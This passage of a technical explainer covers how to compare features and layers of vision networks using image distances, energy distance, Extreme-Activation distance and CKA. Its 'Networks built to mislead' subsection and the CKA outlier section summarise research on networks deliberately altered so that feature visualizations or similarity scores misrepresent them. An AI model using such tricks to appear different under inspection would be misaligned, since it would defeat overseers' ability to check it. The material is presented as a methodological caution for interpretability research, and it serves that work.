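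Zhao and Simoncelli's texture experiment is probably the closest available test, because two of its three methods optimize an image's pixels, starting from noise, much as activation maximization does. For each of nine textures, they computed the average distance between two crops of the same photograph, and between a crop and a synthetic version. They assumed people would see the two real crops as the most similar pair. DreamSim gave this pair the smallest distance for seven of the nine textures, DISTS for four and LPIPS for none.

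Many of the differences were small. For pebbles, the average LPIPS distance was 0.436 between two real crops and 0.429 between a real crop and the Gram-based synthetic version, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 in each case. Some synthetic textures may also be so good that the assumption fails. The clearer result is that the distance between two crops of the same texture varies greatly from texture to texture. The LPIPS distance was 0.13 for cloth and 0.44 for pebbles, so no single threshold can identify images of the same texture.

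DreamSim's success here does not settle which distance to use for visualizations. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025), which concerns rendered views of scenes, reports that DreamSim penalizes flaws in prominent objects more than flaws in the background. In a visualization filled with repeated fragments, it is unclear what counts as the foreground. DreamSim is a natural first choice for visualizations with recognizable objects, and DISTS for those that are mostly texture, but both choices are extrapolations from other kinds of images.

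Another problem arises when the distance is computed with the same network that is being studied. Suppose someone optimizes images for units in VGG and compares them with LPIPS or DISTS, both of which can use VGG. The optimization has pushed certain VGG activations far above their usual values, and these can affect the distance. Two images could then be rated similar or different because of patterns that VGG detects but a person would hardly notice. Using a different network for the distance reduces this risk, though networks trained on the same photographs may be sensitive to some of the same patterns.

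## Comparing two features through their visualizations

An image distance compares two images, but a feature has many visualizations and top-activating examples. Even two images of the same feature are some distance apart, so a distance between features has to account for that spread.

### Distances between sets of images

Suppose the visualizations of one feature are 0.40 apart on average and those of another are 0.50 apart, while an image of the first is on average 0.55 from an image of the second. The 0.55 alone does not show whether the features differ. The *energy distance* subtracts the spread within each feature:

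$$D(X, Y) = 2\,E[d(x, y)] - E[d(x, x')] - E[d(y, y')]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two separately made images of the first feature, $y$ and $y'$ are two of the second, $d$ is the image distance and $E$ is the average. In the example, the energy distance is 2 × 0.55 − 0.40 − 0.50 = 0.20. If two features produce the same images equally often, all three averages are equal and the energy distance is zero.

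The striped visualizations of A, B and C show why the subtraction matters. Starting noise can put A's stripes in any of four positions, and the toy version of LPIPS places the resulting images at distances of 0, 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5 from a given image of A. Two random images of A are therefore 0.875 apart on average. B produces the same stripes, so A and B are also 0.875 apart on average, while A and C are only 0.75 apart. A plain average would therefore make C the nearest neighbour of A. The energy distance also subtracts the spread within each feature, which is 0.875 for A and B but 0 for C, because C's fine stripes give the toy network the same activations wherever they fall. The energy distance is therefore 0 between A and B, and 2 × 0.75 − 0.875 = 0.625 between A and C.

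With few images, the estimate is noisy and can be negative. Five images per feature, the number Bladon and Bent made for each brain region, give 25 distances between features and 10 within each. To check whether the result exceeds chance, a permutation test pools the ten images, splits them into two groups of five in every possible way, and counts how often the energy distance is at least as large as the original. There are 126 such splits, so the smallest possible *p*-value is about 0.008. One image per feature is not enough to estimate the spread within a feature.

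The choice of image distance also affects which differences between features the energy distance can detect. DreamSim is 1 minus a cosine, and LPIPS is a sum of squared differences. With either one, the energy distance reduces to the squared distance between the features' average vectors, so it is zero for any two features with the same average. For example, suppose half of one feature's images have the vector (1, 0, 0) and half have (0, 1, 0), while another feature's images are split evenly between (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.71). The two features have no image vectors in common, but both average to (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the energy distance based on 1 − cos is 0. If we take the square root of each image distance before averaging, the energy distance is zero only when the two features' vectors have the same distribution, and in this example it rises to 0.41.

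### Testing image distances on a unit's images

The energy distance can only be as good as the image distance it uses. Most of the evidence on how well image distances work on a unit's images comes from a task that Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues designed in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants see reference images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) provides a public dataset of more than 130,000 responses to this task.

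*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) scores a unit by the average pairwise similarity of the five dataset images that activate it most. Apart from the sign, this is the within-feature term of the energy distance. The paper measures similarity at three levels. The colour level compares the average colour of two images, the middle level uses LPIPS, and the label level only records whether both images belong to the same class.

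To test the LPIPS version, Klindt and colleagues had a program do the human task. For each new photograph, the program measured the similarity to the nearest of nine strongly activating images, then picked the closer photograph. They checked how well its choices predicted people's choices in four parts of ResNet-50, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score reached 0.71 in the early layers, but the predictions were worse in later ones, so they limited the rest of their analysis to an early layer.

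There they compared single units with directions found by clustering the layer's activations. At all three levels, the program predicted the directions' responses better than the units'. The improvement was largest for colour and smallest for labels, which is plausible for an early layer. Two features can therefore look alike at one level and different at another, so anyone comparing them has to state which level they used.

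Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automate the same task with DreamSim. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images, let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the two new photographs, and let $s$ be the average similarity of a photograph to a set. The predicted probability of a correct choice is

$$p = \sigma\big(c\,[\,s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-) - s(q^-, E^+) + s(q^-, E^-)\,]\big)$$

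where σ is the sigmoid function and the constant *c* sets how confident the program is. The unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 such tasks. Since similarity here is a constant minus distance, the bracket has the form of an energy distance, with two between-set distances minus the two within-set distances. It measures how far a unit's strongly activating images are from its weakly activating ones. Replacing the weakly activating images with those of a second unit would turn it into a comparison of two features.

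Zimmermann and colleagues compared these scores with human results for 767 units from nine models. The correlation was 0.98 for model averages and 0.80 for individual units. Only about 30 people judged each unit, and the resulting noise limits the possible correlation for individual units to about 0.82, according to a simulation. Replacing DreamSim with LPIPS lowered the correlation for units to 0.50, and replacing it with DISTS lowered it to 0.70. All three distances did about equally well on model averages. The choice of image distance therefore matters much more for questions about individual units, such as a comparison of two features, than for model averages.

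The score also predicted new human results. In each of two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units that nobody had tested, then recruited 236 people to do the task. People did best on the high-scoring units, worse on random units, and worst on the low-scoring ones. By contrast, *Scale Alone* found no meaningful relation between how well people understood a unit and either of two simple statistics, the sparsity of its activations and the sharpness of the peak in its activation maps.

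These results are for real photographs. When Zimmermann and colleagues used feature visualizations as the reference images, without refitting anything, the correlation with human results across models was 0.95. This is some evidence that DreamSim can relate optimized images to photographs. However, the correlation is between model averages, and even LPIPS does well on that measure with photographs. The experiment did not test whether DreamSim can tell two similar visualizations apart.

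Both methods score one unit at a time. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) comes closer to comparing features by computing, from example images, how similar two units' concepts should look to people. It also includes a separate user study of this score. The paper reports that its computed measures often did better than the participants, so human answers are an imperfect standard.

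### Letting the network judge

The *Extreme-Activation (EA) distance*, which Bykov and colleagues introduced with DORA, compares two units by how each responds to the other's images instead of by the distance between the images.

1. Collect *n* images that strongly activate each unit. In the natural version, divide the probe set into *n* blocks and take the image from each block with the highest activation. In the synthetic version, make *n* feature visualizations from different starting points.
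2. Run all the images through the network and record the activations of both units.
3. Average the activations over the first unit's images to get a vector of two numbers, one per unit. Do the same for the second unit's images.
4. Convert the cosine similarity of the two vectors $r_{ij}$ and $r_{ji}$ into a distance:

$$d_{EA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1 - \cos(r_{ij}, r_{ji})}$$

Suppose the first unit's images activate it at 10 and the second unit at 2, while the second unit's images activate the first unit at 4 and the second at 8. The vectors are (10, 2) and (4, 8). Their dot product is 56 and their lengths are 10.2 and 8.9, so the cosine is 0.61 and the distance is 0.44. If each unit had zero activation on the other's images, the vectors would be perpendicular and the distance would be 0.71.

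This is the *pair-wise* form. The *layer-wise* form records how every unit in the layer responds to each set of images, so each vector has one entry per unit. Two units are close if their images have similar effects on the whole layer.

In the running example, the pair-wise distances depend on the number of images per feature. With only the top input, the distance between A and C is 0, because input 2 is the top input of both, and the distance between A and B is 0.14. With the top two inputs, the distance is 0 between A and B, 0.26 between A and C, and 0.32 between B and C. A and B have the same top two inputs, and averaging removes the difference in their strengths.

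Because the distance depends on a small number of images, a researcher can look at them to see why two units are close, which a correlation over 50,000 photographs does not explain. The ResNet-18 outputs for "zebra" and "lionfish" respond strongly to each other's images, and the images show that both animals have black and white stripes. Bykov and colleagues also found that the vectors for "Siberian husky" and "Alaskan malamute" were nearly parallel, while those for "Siberian husky" and "aircraft carrier" were perpendicular.

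The natural version uses activations rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the probe set. The synthetic version has no probe set, so it uses raw activations and depends on their offset and scale. In the worked example, adding 10 to all four activations lowers the distance from 0.44 to 0.18. Multiplying only the second unit's activations by 10 instead lowers it to 0.21. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge the problem with offsets but found that the two versions usually gave similar angles. They found the closest agreement when they optimized the synthetic images for longer and took the natural images from larger blocks, which gives more extreme examples.

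#### Agreement with word meanings

Bykov and colleagues tested the distance on output units because the class each one should detect is known. They compared the matrix of distances between all outputs with four matrices of distances between the class names. Three came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy from general to specific, and one came from Word2Vec, which represents words as vectors. The agreement score is the correlation between corresponding entries of two matrices. They averaged it over the four class-name matrices and over eight networks for each of two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

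They also tested whether the distances could identify unusual units. They trained a ResNet-18 on 200 classes of small photographs and the ten handwritten digits from MNIST, then applied five standard outlier detectors to the distances between its 210 outputs. They scored the detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen digit output is rated more unusual than a randomly chosen photograph output.

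| Distance | Agreement, ImageNet | Agreement, CIFAR-100 | Outlier test, mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Pearson | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Spearman | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| EA, natural, pair-wise | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| EA, natural, layer-wise | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| EA, synthetic, pair-wise | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| EA, synthetic, layer-wise | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.76 |

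The natural layer-wise distance agreed best with word meanings in all 16 networks. Bykov and colleagues had tuned the number of images and the block size for agreement with the same four matrices on ResNet-18. Pearson correlation has nothing to tune, so the comparison slightly favours the EA distance, but the tuning probably does not explain a lead in every network. The synthetic layer-wise distance came close to Pearson correlation on ImageNet without using any real images, which makes it useful when the training data are not available.

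Agreement with word meanings is also an imperfect target. Zebras and lionfish are far apart in WordNet, but it can be reasonable for a network to place them close together. Bykov and colleagues warn against designing distances to maximize this agreement, because networks can legitimately group things differently from people.

The outlier results depend heavily on the detector. With one of the five, Pearson correlation and both pair-wise EA distances separated the digits perfectly. With another, Pearson correlation scored 0.53, hardly better than guessing, but the synthetic pair-wise distance scored 1.00. White digits on a black background are also easy to detect. The experiment shows that the synthetic images preserve a large difference between groups of units, but a subtle difference would be a harder test.

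### Whether visualizations show what real images do

Any distance based on feature visualizations relies on the assumption that the visualizations show how a unit responds to ordinary inputs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Don't trust your eyes*, using the class outputs of Inception-V1, an image classifier. If a visualization for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

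In each layer, they computed the Spearman correlation between the activations for two images and averaged it over three kinds of pairs: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph and a visualization of the same class. They then rescaled the result:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\rho_{\text{visualization}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}$$

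A score of 1 means a visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble each other. A score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of another class do. For example, if the correlation is 0.30 between photographs of the same class and 0.20 between photographs of different classes, a visualization whose correlation with photographs of its class is 0.21 scores 0.1.

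The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may differ from a photograph in its colours and edges, but the scores were also low in layers that respond to object parts. They conclude that the visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

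The rescaling makes scores for the early layers harder to interpret. If photographs of the same class are hardly more alike there than photographs of different classes, the denominator is small and the score is unstable. The experiment also covers only the output units of one network and only one visualization method. A unit in a middle layer has fewer layers before it in which the two kinds of image could diverge, so the result may not hold for the hidden units that researchers most often visualize.

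#### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues also constructed networks in which visualizations are completely wrong. One construction adds a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from visualizations with 99.5% accuracy. A manipulated unit, for example one for feathers, behaves as it originally did on photographs but copies a different unit, such as one for doughnuts, when the input looks like a visualization in progress. Manipulating the whole last layer of Inception-V1 this way lowered the network's accuracy from 69.1% to 68.7%.

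In the other construction, all 512 units of a ResNet-50 layer had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change. Every image distance between those visualizations would be close to zero, even though the units respond differently to photographs. The synthetic EA distance would also be misleading for the manipulated classifier, because its feather unit responds to visualizations as a doughnut unit does. The natural EA distance would be almost unaffected, because it uses only photographs.

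Someone would have to tamper with the network to produce these results, which Geirhos and colleagues consider rarely plausible. Their more general mathematical argument is that we can know exactly which inputs maximize and minimize a function and still know little about its values elsewhere. For example, two units might respond only to the amount of fur in an image, measured from 0 to 1, with both at their minimum activation at 0 and their maximum at 1. One stays at its minimum up to 0.5 and then rises, while the other reaches its maximum at 0.5 and stays there. An image optimized to contain as much fur as possible would maximally activate both units, but an image at 0.5 would maximally activate the second and leave the first at its minimum.

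Geirhos and colleagues prove that such a counterexample always exists for neural networks in general. This is a worst-case result, and they leave open how often ordinary training produces such pairs. But it means that a small distance between two visualizations is weaker evidence than a small distance between two activation patterns, which also cover the inputs in between.

#### Evidence that visualizations are still informative

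In experiments by Borowski and colleagues, people who saw synthetic reference images chose the right photograph 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The visualizations therefore contain information about how hidden units respond to photographs. But people who saw strongly activating photographs instead were right 92% of the time, and were faster and more confident. With a single reference image, accuracy was 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference.

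The EA distance results also support this conclusion, since distances computed from purely synthetic images agreed with word meanings about as well as some distances computed from photographs. Neither finding contradicts the layer-by-layer check, because a visualization can activate the right output through unusual patterns in the early layers and still resemble the right kind of object.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and always combining them with real examples. This suggests computing distances from both the visualizations and the real examples, then examining the pairs of features on which the two distances disagree. Either the visualizations or the real examples can be misleading. For the Star Wars unit in CLIP, for example, the ImageNet photographs were misleading.

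### Newer visualization methods

Several recent methods try to keep visualizations closer to real images. Görgün and colleagues compared their method, VITAL, with older ones by having the network classify its own class visualizations. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the intended class, but only 21% of those made by the Fourier method of Olah and colleagues. For the other Fourier images, another output responded more strongly than the intended one. CLIP, which was not used to make the images, recognized the class in 7% of the Fourier images, 67% of VITAL's and 69% of real photographs.

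Görgün and colleagues also plotted how ResNet-50 represents images of five dog breeds in its second-to-last layer. The photographs formed five separate clusters. The Fourier visualizations of all five breeds fell on a single point away from the photographs, while each breed's VITAL visualizations fell in the middle of the cluster for that breed. Two-dimensional plots distort distances, but this one suggests that distances between Fourier visualizations in this layer would make the five breeds look like nearly the same feature.

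In one study, 58 participants also rated VITAL's images higher than the alternatives, and their free descriptions of VITAL's images were closer to the true class names. A blinded test on 100 SAE features compared another recent method, from Zhou and colleagues, with two older ones. Four people and two AI models each saw four images per feature and described what the images had in common. They found the shared concept clearest in the images from the newer method.

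Better images do not necessarily give better distances. VITAL's reference images for a hidden unit are the real patches that activate it most, so its visualizations reflect any gaps in the image collection. Synthetic images were supposed to remove this dependence. If two units share most of their reference patches, their visualizations will look alike partly for that reason. VITAL would probably do better on the layer-by-layer check because it matches activations in earlier layers directly, but the experiments Görgün and colleagues describe do not include this check.

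VITAL also addresses the problem of irrelevant backgrounds, which affects every comparison of real examples. The top images for a unit that detects birds' beaks and a unit that detects sheep may both be full of grass, and an image distance between the two sets would count the grass as a similarity. VITAL weights the activations in earlier layers by how much they contribute to the chosen unit, which reduces the influence of such backgrounds. Researchers who compare photographs can get some of this benefit by cropping each one to the region where the unit is active.

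### Units that respond to several things

Averages are most misleading for units with more than one meaning. Suppose a unit responds to cats and cars, and half of its images show each. Suppose also that the average distance is 0.3 between two images of cats or two images of cars, and 0.9 between an image of a cat and one of a car. The average distance between this unit's images and those of a unit that responds only to cats is then 0.6. The average distance to the images of an exact duplicate is also 0.6, so the plain average does not distinguish a duplicate from a unit that shares only one of the two meanings.

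The energy distance distinguishes the duplicate from the cat unit, since it is 0 for the duplicate and 2 × 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 for the cat unit. However, two units with one meaning each could also be 0.3 apart if their meanings were moderately similar, so the distance alone does not show why the cat unit differs. The spread within each unit's images helps to separate these cases, since it is 0.6 for the mixed unit and 0.3 for the cat unit. Klindt and colleagues' index would also give the mixed unit a low score because its images vary more.

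The result also depends on the rule for comparing one image with a set. Klindt and colleagues' program uses the most similar image in the set, so a photograph of a cat matches the mixed unit's images as well as it matches the cat unit's. Zimmermann and colleagues' program averages over the set, so the mixed unit's car images lower the photograph's similarity to that set. Using the most similar image suits units with several meanings, but it also lets a single unrepresentative image produce a match.

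Like other averages, the EA distance can hide the difference between a unit that fully shares one of a mixed unit's meanings and a unit that responds weakly to both. Suppose the mixed unit has an activation of 10 on cats and cars, and the cat unit has 10 on cats and 0 on cars. The cat unit's average activation on the mixed unit's images is 5, so the vectors are (10, 5) and (10, 10) and the distance is 0.16. The distance would be the same for a third unit that has an activation of 5 on each of the mixed unit's images and whose own images activate both units at 10.

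Bykov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that it appears as a high variance in the activations being averaged. The cat unit's activations on the mixed unit's images are either 10 or 0, while the third unit's are always 5. They leave a proper solution to future work. A simple improvement is to sort each unit's images into groups of similar pictures and compute the distance for each group. In the example, the EA distance to the cat unit is then 0 for the mixed unit's cat pictures and 0.38 for its car pictures, which shows that the units share the cat meaning but not the car meaning.

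Grouping only works if the images cover all of a unit's meanings. Gradient ascent may reach the same peak from every starting point, so a set of visualizations can show only cats even if the unit also responds to cars. The strongest real examples can also show only one meaning if it produces higher activations than the other. The weaker meaning is more likely to appear if we take the top image from each of many small blocks of the probe set, as the natural EA distance does, because some blocks will contain no strong example of the other meaning.

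## Comparing whole layers: centered kernel alignment and its alternatives

The measures so far start from two chosen features. One can instead compare whole layers, such as those from two training runs, by how each layer arranges the same probe inputs. The units don't need to be matched, and the layers can have different widths. Two layers are similar in this sense if inputs that produce similar activations in one also do so in the other, and inputs that produce very different activations in one also do so in the other.

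The most common measure for comparing whole layers is *centered kernel alignment* (CKA). *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) adapted it from earlier statistical work.

### How CKA works

Let $X$ be the $N \times p_1$ matrix of one layer's activations on $N$ probe inputs, and $Y$ the $N \times p_2$ matrix of the other's.

1. Subtract each unit's mean activation over the probe set from its column.
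2. Within each layer, compute the dot product between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs. This gives two similarity matrices, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Both are $N \times N$, however wide the layers are.
3. Multiply the two matrices entry by entry and add up the products.
4. Divide by the lengths of the two matrices, treating each as one long list of numbers.

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

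CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between two similarity matrices. It ranges from 0 to 1.

A *kernel* is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and the dot product is the linear kernel. With any other kernel, one centers the similarity matrix $K$ itself by computing $HKH$, where $H = I - \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, so that every row and column has mean zero. The usual alternative is the RBF kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, which gives more weight to close neighbours when σ is small. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most experiments, and most later work uses the linear one.

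For the linear kernel, the sum in step 3 can also be written in terms of units:

$$\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij} = \text{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top) = \lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2, \qquad \text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

$\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of $Y^\top X$ is the dot product of two units' centered activation patterns, so comparing all pairs of inputs is equivalent to comparing all pairs of units. The second form also uses much smaller matrices when the probe set is large. With 50,000 inputs, $K$ has 2.5 billion entries, while $X^\top X$ for a layer of 512 units has about 262,000. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) proposes averaging the sums over small batches of inputs when even the activations do not fit in memory.

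Suppose one layer consists of features A and B from the running example and another of A and C. After centering, the dot products are 16.83 for A with itself, 15.83 for A and B, 7.83 for A and C, and 3.83 for B and C. The squared dot products of the four pairs with one feature from each layer add up to 610.1. Dividing by the two terms in the denominator, 32.7 and 26.3, gives a CKA of 0.71.

### CKA for single features

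If each layer has only one unit, with centered patterns $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, the formula reduces to

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{(\mathbf{a}^\top \mathbf{b})^2}{(\mathbf{a}^\top \mathbf{a})(\mathbf{b}^\top \mathbf{b})} = r^2$$

Linear CKA between two single features is the square of their Pearson correlation, so it adds no information beyond the correlation. In the running example it is 0.88 for A and B, 0.22 for A and C, and 0.05 for B and C, compared with correlations of 0.94, 0.47 and 0.23. Squaring shrinks moderate similarities much more than high ones. It also removes the sign, so a feature and its exact opposite have a CKA of 1.

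### What CKA ignores

Multiplying all of a layer's activations by a constant or rotating them does not change CKA. Rotation preserves the dot product between the activations for any two inputs, and reordering the units is a special case of rotation. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a measure should be unaffected by rotation because gradient descent largely is. If the initial weights have no preferred direction, training from rotated activations follows an equivalent path.

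The drawback is that CKA does not measure how well individual units match. Suppose one layer has units A and C, and another has units (A + C)/√2 and (A − C)/√2. The second layer is a rotation of the first, so their CKA is exactly 1, although no unit in one has a correlation above 0.86 with any unit in the other. The random rotation that Bau and colleagues applied to a layer of AlexNet would also leave the CKA between the original and rotated layers at 1, although it reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%.

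Trained networks can differ in this way too. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to classify handwritten digits, with an extra loss that pushed hidden units to specialize in single digits. CKA with the baseline networks was 0.976 both with and without the extra loss, and accuracy stayed near 98.5%. But with the extra loss, a measure that compares how the units are arranged, by the similarity of their response patterns, fell from 0.96 to 0.50. CKA missed this difference, although the networks with specialized units also did slightly worse on heavily blurred images (28% correct against 32%).

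Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give a reason to expect units to often match anyway. They consider two networks whose activations are related by a linear map (plus a constant) at two successive layers. A ReLU bends each unit's response at zero, and a linear map cannot remove or relocate that bend. If both networks use the bend in later computation, the individual units in the earlier layer must match up to rescaling. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that for networks with no spare units, trained on hard enough tasks, the choice of comparison measure matters little.

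Their exact theorem guarantees a match only for the share of units that the task requires. If a task needs 100 units and the layer has 512, the guarantee covers about 20% of the layer. Digit classification is easy, so the networks of Bertram and colleagues presumably have far more units than they need, which makes the two results compatible. It is unclear how close large networks come to meeting the theorem's conditions. A high CKA alone is therefore not enough to conclude that two layers contain the same features.

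### Procrustes distance, CCA and RSA

*Procrustes distance* rotates one layer's activations $Y$ to fit the other's, $X$, as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. The best rotation comes from a singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. The singular values are the sizes of the stretches. *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond* (2015) shows that if $Y^\top X = U \Sigma V^\top$, the rotation $Q = UV^\top$ minimizes $\lVert X - YQ \rVert_F^2$. If both layers are centered and scaled so that their squared activations sum to 1, the minimum is $2 - 2\sum_i s_i$, where $s_i$ are the singular values of $Y^\top X$. The sum $\sum_i s_i$ can also serve as a similarity score from 0 to 1. If one layer is narrower, it can be padded with units that are always zero.

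*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) treats two layers as equivalent if an invertible linear map relates them, even one that stretches some directions more than others. It finds a weighted sum of the units in each layer so that the two sums are as correlated as possible, then repeats this with sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is usually the mean of these correlations. For the layers (A, B) and (A, C), the first correlation is 1, because both layers contain A, and the second is 0.70.

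*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, computes a distance between every pair of inputs in each of the two layers and then correlates the two lists of distances. Six inputs give 15 pairs. The table uses Euclidean distance and Pearson correlation.

| Score | Unchanged by rotation | Unchanged by scaling the whole layer | Unchanged by scaling one unit | (A, B) and (A, C) | Same, with C multiplied by 10 |
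|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Procrustes similarity | Yes | Yes | No | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Mean CCA correlation | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| RSA | Yes | Yes | No | 0.69 | 0.13 |

*Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) lists RSA as unaffected by rotation, while *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) describes it as sensitive to rotation. The answer depends on how one measures the distance between inputs. Rotation preserves Euclidean and cosine distances but can change the Pearson correlation between two activation vectors.

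One argument for CCA is that its scores don't change when single units are rescaled, since the next layer's weights can undo any such rescaling. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure with CCA's invariances gives the same result for all layers that have at least as many independent units as there are inputs. In the running example, which has six inputs, five independent units are enough after centering, and any two such layers have a CCA score of 1. Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the scale of different directions is informative, because networks trained from different starting weights develop similar dominant directions.

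### The weight of dominant directions

The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared singular values of $Y^\top X$, while Procrustes similarity sums the singular values without squaring them. CKA therefore depends more on the directions in which both layers vary most.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, work out the effect by replacing one principal component of a dataset with noise of equal variance. The principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component *i*, comparing the original data with the altered version gives approximately

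$$\text{CKA} \approx 1 - \frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{Procrustes similarity} \approx 1 - \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

Suppose three components account for 90%, 9% and 1% of the variance. Replacing the middle one with noise lowers CKA only to 0.99 and Procrustes similarity to 0.91. Replacing the largest lowers them to 0.01 and 0.10. Cloos and colleagues confirmed the pattern on five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains.

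They also started from random noise and adjusted it by gradient ascent until its similarity to the recordings was close to 1. When they optimized for CKA, the result could score near the maximum even though a classifier recovered less about the monkey's task from it than from the real recordings. On the one dataset where they mapped which scores can occur together, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not the reverse. They found no universal threshold for a good score. On an angle-based version of Procrustes similarity, a score above 0.5 was enough to recover most of the task information in one dataset, but another required more than 0.8.

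This weighting is reasonable for summarizing a layer's main structure, since small components may be mostly noise. It is less suited to studying individual features. A feature active on one input in a thousand usually contributes little variance, so a layer could gain or lose it with almost no change in CKA.

### The same-layer test

CKA became popular largely because of one experiment. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, which predicts one layer's activations from the other's, and 15.1% for the best CCA variant. Guessing among the nine candidate layers would be correct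 about 11% of the time.

The experiment showed that the choice of measure partly explains why earlier studies had suggested that the middle layers of separately trained networks have little in common. But the test only requires the right layer to score higher than the others, so it does not show that a value such as 0.8 means the same thing in different networks. CKA's advantage depended on the architecture. On Transformers, the design behind most language models, all the measures did better than chance, and one version of CCA was among the best.

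CKA can also be high between layers that have learned very different things. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) compared a normally trained image classifier with an untrained one and with one that had memorized random labels. CKA was high between their early layers, although the filters looked completely different and were not equally useful for classification.

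### Outliers and shifted groups

Because CKA squares large values, a few inputs can determine the result. In the earlier example, raising A's activation on input 2 from 4 to 40 lowers its CKA with B from 0.88 to 0.31 and raises its CKA with C from 0.22 to 0.55.

Davari and colleagues prove a general version. Take a copy of a layer's activations and move some of the inputs a distance *c* in one direction, leaving a share ρ of at most half, the set *S*, in place. As *c* grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

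$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{\lVert \text{mean of } S \rVert^2}{\text{mean squared length of all inputs}} \cdot \sqrt{d}$$

where *d* is the layer's effective number of dimensions. The same limit holds if only a single input moves, with that input as *S*. For 10,000 inputs, 25 effective dimensions and one input of typical length, the limit is about 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 inputs have not moved. The reason is that the outlier eventually accounts for nearly all the variance in the copy.

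Procrustes similarity falls to about 0.01 in the same example, so switching to it does not solve the problem. The mean CCA correlation would hardly change, because one outlier can disturb at most one of the canonical correlations.

In experiments on an image classifier, a single input had to move very far to have this effect, but a whole class could have it by moving much less. Davari and colleagues shifted one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. One linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy, yet CKA fell almost to zero. They also retrained the network to produce chosen CKA values while keeping its outputs the same. They could make all its layers look similar or all look different, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.5%. The network raised the similarity between layers by moving part of one class away from everything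 else, although the training did not specify this change.

Those networks were altered deliberately, and Davari and colleagues say that the problem may never arise in many applications. But they cite work that found it occurring naturally, where a few dominant inputs caused the high CKA between late layers of very large networks. Outliers can therefore raise CKA as well as lower it, depending on whether the same inputs dominate both layers. A simple check is to remove the inputs with the longest activation vectors and compute CKA again.

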